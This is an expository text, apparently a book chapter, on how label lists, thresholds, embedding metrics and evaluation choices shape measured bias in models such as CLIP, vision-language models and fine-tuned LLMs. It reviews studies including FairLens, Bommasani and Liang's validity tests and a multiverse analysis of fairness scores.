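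The same income threshold can also define a different target in a different dataset. Ding and colleagues compared the 1994 data with a much larger census dataset from 2018, using a threshold of $50,000 for both. The gap in true positive rates between White and Black people was 11.5 percentage points in the old data and 14.8 in the new, which they take as evidence that more data and the passage of time don't automatically reduce disparities. But some of the increase may come from the change in target, because about 24 per cent of people earned over $50,000 in the old data and about 37 per cent in the new.

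### When the user writes the labels

In the health programme and the income data, the outcome was fixed before training. With CLIP, an image model that OpenAI released in 2021, the user chooses the possible answers after training. CLIP places images and texts in the same vector space. *CLIP*, OpenAI's introduction to the model, explains that it learned to identify which of 32,768 pieces of text had accompanied a given image online.

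To make a classifier, the user writes a list of labels L. The software puts each label l into a phrase such as "a photo of a dog" and calculates a vector v_l for it. An image with vector u then gets

the label l in L with the highest cos(u, v_l)

Recent tests such as *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* (2025) use the same method. Every image gets a label from the list, even if no label fits well.

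*Evaluating CLIP* (Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues, 2021) used this method on 10,000 photographs from FairFace, a collection of faces balanced by race, sex and age. It started with 14 labels that combined a race with a sex, then added three related to crime ("thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person") and four non-human ones ("animal" and three kinds of ape). CLIP gave a crime-related label to 16.5 per cent of male faces and 9.8 per cent of female ones. The rates by race were as follows.

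| Race in FairFace | Crime-related label | Non-human label |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 16.4% | 14.4% |
| White | 24.9% | 5.5% |
| Indian | 24.4% | 7.6% |
| Latino | 10.8% | 3.7% |
| Middle Eastern | 19.7% | 2.0% |
| Southeast Asian | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| East Asian | 1.3% | 0.0% |

The non-human labels fell most often on Black people, which repeats an old racist insult. The high crime-related rate for White people is more surprising, but the competing labels may help to explain it. When Wolfe and Caliskan (2022) gave CLIP the phrase "a photo of a person" alongside labels for race, CLIP ranked it first for 47.9 per cent of White faces but for no more than 5 per cent of Black, Asian, Indian or Latino faces. If CLIP matches White faces only weakly with labels that mention their race, a crime-related label can rank first more easily, even without a strong link between White faces and crime.

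### Adding "child"

People under 20 received the crime-related and non-human labels most often, so Agarwal and colleagues reran the test with one more label, "child". These are the percentages of images that received any of the seven offensive labels.

| Age | Original list | With "child" added |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 30.3% | 2.3% |
| 3–9 | 35.0% | 4.3% |
| 10–19 | 29.5% | 14.7% |
| 20–29 | 16.3% | 15.0% |
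| 30–39 | 13.9% | 13.4% |
| 40–49 | 18.5% | 18.2% |
| 50–59 | 19.1% | 18.6% |
| 60–69 | 16.2% | 15.5% |
| Over 70 | 10.4% | 9.4% |

Three labels are enough to show how this happens. The similarities here are invented.

| Photograph | "man" | "criminal" | "child" | Result without "child" | Result with "child" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boy of six | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.27 | criminal | child |
| Boy of sixteen | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.21 | criminal | criminal |
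| Man of forty | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.15 | man | man |

CLIP gives the image of the six-year-old a low score for "criminal" but an even lower one for "man". Once "child" is available as a label, it gets the highest score. "Child" scores lower for the sixteen-year-old, which may be why the rate for teenagers only halved.

Under this rule, a new label can take images away from the old labels but can't move an image from one old label to another. The rates for the seven offensive labels could therefore only fall or stay the same, so a fall alone doesn't show that the model is better. The experiment is informative because the rates fell much more for some age groups than for others. With the original list, children aged 3 to 9 received offensive labels two and a half times as often as people in their thirties. With "child" added, the disparity reversed, and children received offensive labels a third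 as often as people in their thirties.

### Other choices in the list

The size and direction of a disparity also depend on which insult the analyst tests. *Uncovering Bias in Foundation Models* (January 2025) reports how often CLIP applied several words to two groups of photographs from CelebA, a collection of celebrity pictures. The rates for the first and second groups were 66.7 and 42.5 per cent for "fraudster" (a gap of about 24 points), 8.9 and 2.2 per cent for "criminal" (about 7 points), and 1.5 and 0.2 per cent for "thief" (about 1 point). For "liar", the second group had the higher rate, at 3.4 per cent compared with 2.9 per cent.

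Some tests compare two insulting descriptions with each other. *Breaking Language Barriers or Reinforcing Bias?* (2025) follows early work on CLIP by contrasting phrases such as "photo of a Black man criminal" and "photo of a Black man animal" in multilingual models. If an analyst records only which phrase ranks higher, they can't tell a strong link with crime from a weak link with animals.

When a classifier can return several labels, the analyst also has to decide how probable a label must be to count. Agarwal and colleagues gave CLIP photographs of members of the US Congress and a list of 300 occupations. With a minimum probability of 4 per cent, the most probable labels for both sexes included "lawmaker" and "congressman". With a minimum of 0.5 per cent, "nanny" and "housekeeper" began to appear for women, and "prisoner" and "mobster" for men. The labels were worse overall at the lower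 threshold, but they included associations that did not appear at the higher one.

Even unused labels can affect a summary score. For two groups, *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* measures disparity in a list C of classes as

ΔDP = (1/|C|) Σ |P(label is c | group 1) − P(label is c | group 2)|

where the sum runs over every class c and |C| is the number of classes. Its test uses 52 occupations. If an analyst added 52 more that CLIP never chose, the score would halve without a single prediction changing. Scores of this kind are comparable only between models that use the same list.

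### "Cannot tell" as an answer

Many newer vision-language models answer questions about an image in writing instead of comparing the image's vector with those of labels. An analyst can give them the option of declining to answer, but they don't always use it. *FairLens* (Khazaie, Radwan and Raza, 2026) tested eight models on 1,505 photographs of faces, with questions about hiring, law and health care. Some questions couldn't be answered from the picture, such as whether the person was a nurse or a doctor, and "Cannot tell" was among the options. These are the results for four of the models on such questions.

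| Model | Answered anyway | Largest gap between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Ovis2.5 | 5.4% | 7.1 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.9% | 4.4 points |
| Qwen3-VL | 31.9% | 8.1 points |
| Llama-3.2-Vision | 99.0% | 0.7 points |

Llama-3.2-Vision has the smallest gap because it made unsupported judgments about nearly everyone, so an auditor who looked only at the gap would rank it first. Adding a suitable option is less reliable here than adding "child" was for CLIP, because the model also has to recognise when the option applies.

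Khazaie and colleagues kept the options in the same order for every model to avoid position effects. This makes the comparison consistent but doesn't remove those effects. Zhang (2026) tested seven vision-language models in *Option Order and Labels in Jev-Style Visual Decisions* and found that reversing the list changed between 3.5 and 36 per cent of answers on most datasets, and 30 to 45 per cent on the MMMU benchmark. Averaging over rotated versions of the list made answers more stable, but not always more accurate. Zhang did not measure gaps between social groups. A gap may survive reordering if reordering affects all groups equally, but a bias audit would have to use more than one order to check this.

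### Did the model change?

The "child" experiment did not change CLIP itself. Its vectors for each photograph and for the word "criminal" stayed the same, so any prejudice in the model must still be there. There are therefore two things to measure. One is the bias of the embeddings, which an analyst can measure with WEAT's association score by using the two groups' photographs in place of seed words. The other is the disparity in the decisions of a classifier built from those embeddings. Suppose every image in group 1 has a similarity of 0.24 to "criminal" and every image in group 2 has 0.22. The embedding bias is 0.02 regardless of the classifier's other labels. If the classifier has only one other label, its disparity depends on how similar the images are to that label.

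| Similarity of both groups to the other label | Group 1 labelled "criminal" | Group 2 labelled "criminal" | Disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0% | 0% | 0 points |
| 0.23 | 100% | 0% | 100 points |
| 0.20 | 100% | 100% | 0 points |

So a disparity of zero is not evidence that the embeddings are unbiased. A large disparity can also arise when both groups are equally similar to "criminal", if the other label fits one group better. This may have happened with the White faces in FairFace.

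Some recent studies measure bias in the embeddings directly. *Vision-Language Models display a strong gender bias* (2025) compares photographs of faces with statements about kinds of work, using only cosine similarity to separate the encoder from any classifier. It also reassigns the gender labels to estimate how much apparent bias would arise by chance. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) traces such associations to the training data, where simple counts of what appears together predict 60 to 70 per cent of the gender bias in CLIP. That part of the bias exists before any user writes a list of labels. It can also affect users who never write one, because *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models* (2025) follows biases from the embeddings into the results of searches that match images with text. Direct measurement avoids the problem of competing labels, but the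 problems of seed words and distance remain because the results still depend on the analyst's phrases and on cosine similarity.

Bias can also enter between the embeddings and the decision. In *When Pointing Becomes Profiling*, Azizi, Razmara and colleagues (2026) studied SteerViT, which adds a small trainable part to a fixed image model so that it can point to whatever a user names. They showed it grids of four people. When the grid had two men and two women and the prompt was "the person", SteerViT picked a woman 15.4 per cent of the time. With the added part switched off, the most prominent person in the fixed model's output was a woman about 55 per cent of the time. SteerViT also picked the Black person 9.2 percentage points more often for prompts about crime than for prompts about occupations.

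The fixed model encodes race and sex, so it supplies the information that the added part misuses. But with the added part off, the output doesn't depend on the prompt, so this control can't show whether the fixed model links crime with race. A test on the six layers that bring in the text gives better evidence. When Azizi and colleagues gave the crime prompt to only the last two layers and "the person" to the other four, 93 per cent of the crime effect remained.

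SteerViT has to point at someone, just as CLIP has to choose a label. Azizi and colleagues added an option to abstain and trained the system to treat people alike when they differ only in race or sex, without changing the fixed image model. Together, these changes reduced the crime effect from 9.2 points to 1.4. The equal-treatment training alone reduced it to −0.2, so the reduction did not depend on the option to abstain. That option let the system refuse prompts such as "the criminal", but it refused only 62 per cent of sensitive words it had not seen in training, compared with 99.8 per cent of those it had.

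## Can tests show that one representation is better than another?

A designer needs a relevant test to justify a choice of representation. A low bias score is not enough, because CLIP's disparities changed with the list of labels even though its vectors stayed the same. A stronger test compares the score with something measured separately, such as the decisions of a system that uses the representation.

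### Embedding scores and the behaviour of applications

Researchers who reduce bias in embeddings usually hope to make the systems built on them fairer. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) tested whether this happens. They trained word2vec and fastText embeddings (fastText builds a word's vector partly from fragments of the word) and used them in two kinds of system. One works out whom a pronoun refers to. In "The nurse treated the farmer because she was screaming", it should pick the farmer, but it may fail more often when the farmer is a woman. The other detects hate speech in English or Spanish tweets. The researchers measured gaps between groups in precision (the share of the system's positive answers that are correct) and recall (the true positive rate).

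To create many embeddings with different amounts of bias, the researchers either removed less than 5 per cent of the training text, choosing sentences that fit or contradict a stereotype, or moved words such as "she" and "housekeeper" closer together or further apart in a finished embedding. For every version they calculated the WEAT effect size and the gaps in the application. If WEAT predicts behaviour, the gaps should rise and fall with the effect size.

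| System | Rose and fell together | Moved in opposite directions |
|---|---|---|
| English pronouns | word2vec, precision and recall | – |
| English hate speech | recall, after moving finished vectors | recall, after changing the text |
| Spanish hate speech, against women | – | fastText, precision |
| Spanish hate speech, against migrants | fastText, recall, after changing the text | word2vec, precision |

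No pattern held across tasks, languages and methods. WEAT and the application test agreed most clearly for pronouns with word2vec, where both depend on words about careers. The researchers think the one positive result for Spanish is probably noise.

The choice of embedding could change which group a system served worse. With unaltered vectors trained on English tweets, the fastText system's precision was 10 points higher for hate speech aimed at men than for hate speech aimed at women, while the word2vec system's was 4 points lower.

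Part of the failure may come from WEAT's effect size rather than the vectors, because the effect size can fall when associations grow stronger. The Spanish results are weaker evidence than the English ones, since Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues had fewer Spanish embeddings and only one word list for each kind of bias. They had to rewrite the existing Spanish lists because almost all the nouns for both science and art were grammatically feminine. They still consider WEAT useful for describing human texts, but they advise developers to measure bias in the application.

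An analyst who measures bias in the application still has to choose how to compare groups. Czarnowska, Vyas and Shah (2021), in *Quantifying Social Biases in NLP*, reviewed 146 papers and showed that 22 measures of bias in language systems are versions of three general forms. One form compares pairs of groups, another compares each group with a background such as all the test cases, and the third compares all the groups at once. Suppose three groups of equal size have error rates of 5, 10 and 15 per cent. The average gap between pairs is 6.7 points, the average distance from the overall rate is 3.3 points, and the range is 10 points. All three figures are correct, but an analyst comparing two systems has to use the same form for both.

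### Comparing a model with its own base

The evidence on language models is mixed. According to *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025), the early negative results came mainly from static embeddings, while studies of language models have found both weak and fairly strong links between internal bias and behaviour. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) notes that earlier studies used different measures for the model and the application, and reports that bias carries over from one to the other when the measure is the same. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026), however, notes that an internal bias score can change without any change in behaviour.

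Jeliński, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States*, asked a narrower question. When someone fine-tunes a model, meaning trains it further on new data, does a shift in its hidden states go along with a change in the bias of its answers? Fine-tuning can move all the vectors, so a sentence's coordinates before and after aren't directly comparable. The team therefore described each sentence x by its similarity to a fixed list of anchor sentences, a₁ to aₘ:

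r(x) = [cos(e(x), e(a₁)), …, cos(e(x), e(aₘ))]

where e(x) is the average of the model's final hidden states for the sentence. They used 1,000 neutral anchors, such as "Women use technology in their daily routines." Each model calculates its own similarities, so the first number in r(x) always stands for similarity to the first anchor, whichever model produced it.

The researchers then took 50 neutral sentences about a group, 100 positive sentences and 100 negative ones, and calculated

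B = average distance to the negative sentences − average distance to the positive sentences

ΔB = B in the fine-tuned model − B in the base model

using straight-line distance between the lists of similarities. With two anchors and invented figures, a sentence about a group might be at (0.5, 0.5) in both models. In the base model, a positive sentence is at (0.8, 0.5) and a negative one at (0.5, 0.1), so B is 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1. In the fine-tuned model they are at (0.9, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.3), so B is 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2. ΔB is −0.3, which means that the group has moved towards the negative sentences.

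To produce models with different amounts of bias, Jeliński and colleagues fine-tuned three open models on harmless data and on partly harmful data, then blended the two versions in five proportions. They did this both by training all the weights and by using LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. They compared ΔB with changes on three benchmarks that score the models' answers for harmfulness (WildGuardMix), agreement with stereotypes (DecodingTrust) and toxicity (ToxiGen). In the table, r is the correlation, which should be negative. AUC is the chance that ΔB is lower for a random case of increased bias than for a random case without an increase, so guessing would give 0.5.

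| Benchmark | Model | r, all weights | AUC, all weights | r, LoRA | AUC, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix | Mistral | −0.67 | 0.93 | −0.61 | 0.78 |
| WildGuardMix | Llama | −0.68 | 0.89 | −0.65 | 0.92 |
| WildGuardMix | Gemma | −0.37 | 0.78 | −0.04 | 0.77 |
| DecodingTrust | Mistral | −0.82 | 0.75 | −0.77 | 0.99 |
| DecodingTrust | Llama | −0.84 | 0.91 | −0.75 | 0.92 |
| DecodingTrust | Gemma | −0.34 | 0.76 | −0.14 | 0.65 |
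| ToxiGen | Mistral | −0.19 | 0.78 | −0.43 | 0.86 |
| ToxiGen | Llama | −0.62 | 0.91 | −0.50 | 0.74 |
| ToxiGen | Gemma | −0.31 | 0.69 | −0.25 | 0.69 |

The correlation is statistically significant in 15 of the 18 settings, and remains so in 14 when the analysis accounts for dependence between results for different groups in the same model. Gemma has the weakest results overall. The researchers think the most likely reason is its size, about half that of the other two models, but they did not control for other differences between the models.

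The anchors don't remove the problem of scale, since stretching an axis also changes the similarities to the anchors. The reason to use the method is that it works better than the alternatives. In a comparison on Llama and WildGuardMix, its AUC was 0.96, compared with 0.78 for the sentence version of WEAT. But this advantage depends on using straight-line distance between the lists, because with cosine similarity the AUC was also 0.78. A measure of how far the hidden states had moved in any direction reached 0.86, so much of what ΔB detects on this benchmark may just be that the model has changed.

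In a further experiment, Jeliński and colleagues trained 21 new versions of Llama on data that was between 0 and 100 per cent harmful. ΔB again correlated with DecodingTrust, at −0.87, but mostly because both changed sharply between 0 and 10 per cent harmful data. Among the versions trained on any harmful data, the correlation was only −0.22. They conclude that ΔB can show that a model has had harmful training, but not how much harmful data was used or which groups the training affects. They also haven't ruled out that ΔB partly reflects how readily a model refuses to answer.

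These results are compatible with the failure of WEAT. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues altered an embedding, froze it, and trained a separate system to use it, and that system could learn to compensate for the alteration. Jeliński and colleagues compared a model's hidden states with that model's answers, and the harmful training changed both at once. They also measured how harmful the answers about a group were, rather than whether a system made more errors for one group than another.

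A shift in hidden states can therefore be a useful warning sign after fine-tuning, especially since the check takes about three minutes, while the benchmarks take between nine minutes and two and a half hours. But it doesn't give a designer a reason to prefer the vectors with the lowest bias score. Jeliński and colleagues warn that a model trained to keep ΔB small won't necessarily give less biased answers.

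### Testing the measures themselves

Researchers can also test whether a score that doesn't predict behaviour still measures something real. In *Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement*, Bommasani and Liang (2024) turned the kind of validity checks that Jacobs and Wallach recommend into eight tests, and applied some of them to older bias scores as well as their own.

Their measure makes the benchmark for zero bias an explicit part of the formula. It divides a word's associations with each group by their total and compares the resulting shares p with the shares p₀ that the analyst would regard as unbiased:

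bias = Σ |p − p₀|

where the sum runs over all the groups. If "nurse" has an average similarity of 0.45 to female words and 0.25 to male words, its shares are 0.64 and 0.36. Compared with equal association, the bias is 0.14 + 0.14, or about 0.29. Compared with a workforce that is 90 per cent female, it is about 0.51, in the opposite direction. Stating the benchmark lets readers see what "biased" means. The formula assumes that associations are not negative, whereas cosines can be, in which case the shares may make no sense.

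The earlier version of the paper, *Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement* (2022), gives the detailed results.

| Criterion | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Eight stereotyped or gendered occupations | Scores fit US stereotypes, except for "librarian" in Wikipedia |
| Content validity | Match between the formula and the definition of bias | Argued, not measured |
| Convergent validity | Automatic counts compared with human judgments of the same text | Correlation of 0.90 |
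| Predictive validity | Comparison with employment figures | Mixed |
| Hypothesis validity | Use in studies of GPT-2 and of debiasing | Produced new findings |
| Consequential validity | Effects of using the measure | Largely unknown |
| Agreement between annotators | Five researchers judging 40 passages | Kappa of 0.79 |
| Sensitivity | Shorter word lists and changes to the formula | Rank correlations of 0.79 to 1.00 with the original scores |

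The sensitivity test is easier to pass than the one Zhang and colleagues ran with ten gender pairs. A shortened list contains only words from the original list, so the two lists' scores are bound to be related. A rank correlation, like Cronbach's alpha, is also unaffected when every score shifts by the same amount.

To test predictive validity, Bommasani and Liang compared embedding scores with census figures for 104 occupations, using rank correlation. They gave every measure the same word lists, so any difference between their results comes from the formulas. One test followed the average gender score by decade across the twentieth century, and the other compared individual occupations in 2010.

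| Measure | Decades | Occupations in 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Bommasani and Liang | 0.83 | 0.42 |
| Garg and colleagues, cosine | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Garg and colleagues, straight-line distance | 0.13 | 0.55 |
| Caliskan and colleagues | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| Bolukbasi and colleagues | 0.26 | 0.05 |
| RIPA | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| Manzini and colleagues | −0.65 | 0.19 |

The new measure did best on trends but worse than three older ones on individual occupations. Its lead on trends is small, given that there are only about ten decades to compare. Its main advantage is handling more than two groups. For three ethnic groups, its correlations with the employment figures were 0.84 and 0.37.

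The table is better evidence against the measures at the bottom. Bolukbasi and colleagues' score and RIPA both use a principal component, while the more successful scores use averages, and Bommasani and Liang suspect that the principal component is the problem. Changing the distance measure also lowered the correlation with trends from 0.76 to 0.13 in this comparison, although Garg and colleagues had found cosine and straight-line distance almost interchangeable after scaling every vector to length 1.

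The measure by Manzini and colleagues fails for a reason that needs no data. For "scientist", with "man" and "woman" as the seed words, it is proportional to

cos(scientist, man) + cos(scientist, woman)

Suppose a formula measures gender bias by adding a word's similarities to the two genders. A word with similarities of 0.5 and 0.5 leans neither way but scores 1.0, while a word with similarities of 0.6 and 0.1 leans clearly towards one gender but scores only 0.7. Anyone who wants to measure unequal association can reject this formula, whatever they think about gender or the right benchmark.

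A bad measure can reverse the conclusion about which representation is better. Bommasani and Liang re-examined eight debiased embeddings, each of which had improved on the measure its designers targeted. They report that bias increased in seven of the eight by their own measure, though the published figure for one of those seven did not change. Six of the eight had targeted the measure that adds similarities together, so their failure is unsurprising. Only one embedding, debiased with Bolukbasi and colleagues' method, improved on both measures, and its score on Bommasani and Liang's measure fell from 0.011 to 0.004.

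Bommasani and Liang's study of GPT-2 adds to the doubts about predicting a model's behaviour from its vectors. GPT-2's hidden states were more gender-biased than its training text, but the text it generated was slightly less so. They caution that the extra bias in the hidden states could still appear after someone fine-tunes the model for another task.

### Asking people what describes them

The people a system describes can also judge whether it has recorded the right things. In *Uniqueness-Aware Feature Engineering for Representing Humans in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Elstner and Potthast (2026) propose asking them, or someone who knows them well, such as a caseworker or teacher, to list the features they consider relevant to the decision. The designer pools the lists and keeps every feature that appears on at least a fraction τ (the prevalence threshold) of them. The system then uses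 the same features for everyone.

Suppose ten people apply for a loan. Eight mention their income, five mention paying their rent on time, and one mentions a career break to care for a parent. With τ = 0.2, the system records income and rent but not the career break. If the person who took the break mentioned only the break and their income, the system covers half of what they consider relevant.

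Elstner and Potthast define coverage as the number of features that appear in both the person's list and the system's list, divided by the number that appear in either. By that formula, the applicant with the career break has a coverage of one third, because the system also records rent. But the figures they report are the share of a person's own features that the system keeps, which is one half for this applicant. A system that records everything about everyone would get a perfect score on the share kept, but a lower score under the formula because it records many features that people consider irrelevant.

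A higher threshold leaves out more rare features. This can make predictions more accurate, since a model can't learn much from a feature that only one or two people have. But it also leaves some people poorly described. Elstner and Potthast demonstrated the trade-off with 400 artificial people in four groups and 570 possible features.

| Threshold τ | Features kept | Average coverage | Coverage of worst-covered group | Accuracy |
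|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 539 | 99% | 99% | 69% |
| 0.02 | 236 | 92% | 71% | 72% |
| 0.10 | 95 | 70% | 54% | 67% |
| 0.45 | 10 | 20% | 20% | 52% |

They chose τ = 0.02, the most accurate threshold among those with an average coverage of at least 60 per cent. The 60 per cent minimum is a value judgment, and they say institutions and society should set it. The chosen threshold was only three points more accurate than keeping everything, with a reported spread of almost five points either way, so the gain may be due to chance. Coverage of the worst-covered group, about 5 per cent of the population, fell much more clearly, from 99 to 71 per cent.

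Elstner and Potthast used artificial data and gave each group some features of its own. A feature found only in a small group is necessarily rare in the whole population, so the demonstration shows how a threshold can disadvantage minorities but not how often it does. Better coverage also did not mean better predictions. At the chosen threshold, the group with the lowest coverage had an accuracy of 73 per cent, the same as the overall accuracy in the breakdown by group. The group with the highest coverage, at 94 per cent, had the lowest accuracy, at 63 per cent. Some groups were very small, but these results do not support using coverage as a substitute for checking errors.

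Real people may also forget relevant facts or not know what predicts the outcome, and some describe their circumstances better than others, as Elstner and Potthast acknowledge. Loan applicants have a reason to leave out anything that counts against them. The method is therefore better for finding what a form misses than for deciding what a lender should use. In the demonstration, 79 of 100 new arrivals listed at least one feature that nobody in the original population had mentioned, which could prompt a designer to revise the form.

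*Representation Fidelity* (2026), by the same two researchers, compares a form with a free-text description. An annotator marks every piece of information in the text that the form lacks or gives in less detail, such as "nurse" where the form has "skilled employee". The score is the total of these marks, so a higher "representation fidelity" means that the form leaves out more, despite the name.

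The researchers had six language models each write five loan application letters for every one of the 1,000 applicants in the German credit dataset, 30,000 letters in total. Two experts annotated 47 of them and found an average of about 24 additional pieces of information per letter. The experts' agreement, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.77 when overlapping passages with the same label counted as a match, but 0.34 when the passages had to begin and end at the same words. An automatic measure based on distances between word embeddings had a correlation of at most 0.48 with the experts' totals, so it can't yet replace the experts.

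We can learn little about real applicants from the figure of 24, because the researchers wanted letters that added plausible details to the profiles. Longer letters also tend to score higher, whether or not the extra details matter to a lender. Elstner and Potthast accept that there is no principled threshold for good fidelity and recommend comparing only systems that make the same kind of decision. Even then, someone has to judge whether a missing detail was relevant.

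### Reporting every combination of choices

When several choices are defensible, an analyst can report the results of each. Psychologists developed this method, called multiverse analysis, after many published findings failed to replicate. The analyst lists the decisions in a study and the reasonable options for each, then repeats the analysis for every combination, or "universe".

In *One Model Many Scores*, Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023) applied multiverse analysis to models that predict which low-income Americans have public health insurance. They built 61,440 models by varying nine design decisions, including whether to use race and sex as features, whether to group ages and incomes into bands, which kind of model to train and where to set the cut-off. They then evaluated each model in 28 ways by varying three further decisions: whether to compare all racial categories or merge everyone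 except White people into one group, whether to leave certain small groups out of the test, and which part of the population to test on. This produced 1,720,320 scores.

Each score is the gap between groups in true positive rates or in false positive rates, whichever is larger, so it runs from 0 (no gap) to 1. With more than two groups, it uses the two furthest apart. The 61,440 models' scores covered this whole range under a single method of evaluation. Accuracy was only weakly related to the score (a correlation of 0.19), so a designer could often find a model that was fairer by this measure and no less accurate.

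Removing race or sex from the features had little effect on its own. How the researchers split the data between training and testing mattered most, accounting for 38 per cent of the variation in the scores. The combination of the split and the cut-off accounted for a further 31 per cent. Most designers would treat the split as a technicality and not report it.

The choice of evaluation affected the score almost as much as the choice of model. For 94.5 per cent of the models, the score changed by at least 0.9 depending only on how the researchers evaluated them. One model scored 0.64 and another 1.00 when tested on everyone with all racial categories kept separate, yet each scored a perfect 0 under some other evaluation. Simson and colleagues call the deliberate use of this freedom "fairness hacking". A company could run all 28 evaluations and publish only the best result, without changing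 the model's predictions.

Multiverse analysis makes this harder to hide. If the company has to publish all 28 scores, readers can see that its result of 0 is unusual and which decisions produced it. Calculating the scores for a finished model takes little compute, because nobody has to retrain it. Even the larger analysis of design decisions doesn't require every model, since a random 1 per cent was enough to identify the most important decisions almost perfectly.

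Very small groups probably account for much of the range. The data have nine racial categories, and the smallest contains about one person in 10,000. If the test data include only one insured person from that category, its true positive rate is either 0 or 100 per cent, and the gap with some other group will be large whatever the model does. Merging the smaller categories reduces this noise but can hide a real disparity against one of them. The range alone doesn't show whether a gap is noise or a real disparity, so an analyst should also report the size of each group and the uncertainty of each score.

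The range of scores depends on which evaluation practices Simson and colleagues chose to include. Some are practices they strongly discourage, such as leaving small groups out of the evaluation, but which other researchers use. Because the 28 scores come from bad evaluations as well as good ones, their average shouldn't be taken as the model's true disparity. Averaging also counts every evaluation equally, which is itself a choice of weighting, as counting every predicate equally was in Watanabe's theorem. The results come from one dataset, and Simson and colleagues don't claim that the same decisions matter most elsewhere.

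### What a range of results can settle

Suppose a lender can describe applicants by length of employment or by on-time rent payments, and the two predict repayment equally well. An auditor measures the gap in true positive rates in three ways, with these invented results.

| Evaluation | Length of employment | Rent payments |
|---|---|---|
| Two broad groups | 6 points | 2 points |
| Six groups, largest gap | 14 points | 9 points |
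| Six groups, one city only | 11 points | 7 points |

Rent payments produce the smaller gap in all three evaluations. People who disagree about which evaluation is right can therefore still agree that rent payments are the better description, provided that the differences are larger than chance would explain and the three evaluations include the ones they care about. Similarly, they can agree on the direction of a disparity if its whole range lies on one side of zero, as the ranges for inferred race do.

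If the figures in the last row were reversed, the auditor would have to argue about whether that row should count. Part of that argument is factual, since a test in one city is relevant to a lender that operates only there and much less relevant to a national lender. Whether to compare six groups or two depends partly on statistics and partly on which groups are entitled to protection from unequal treatment. If the fairer description were also less accurate, the lender would have to decide how many more mistakes are acceptable and for whom.

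Choosing between representations can take both evidence and judgment, as the *Griggs* case on diploma requirements shows. In the example based on it, the gap in promotions was 20 points overall but zero among employees with a diploma, and a multiverse analysis would report both figures. The company can collect evidence about whether people with diplomas do the job better, which would help decide which figure matters. But the rule that an employer must justify a requirement by its relevance to the job came from the law.
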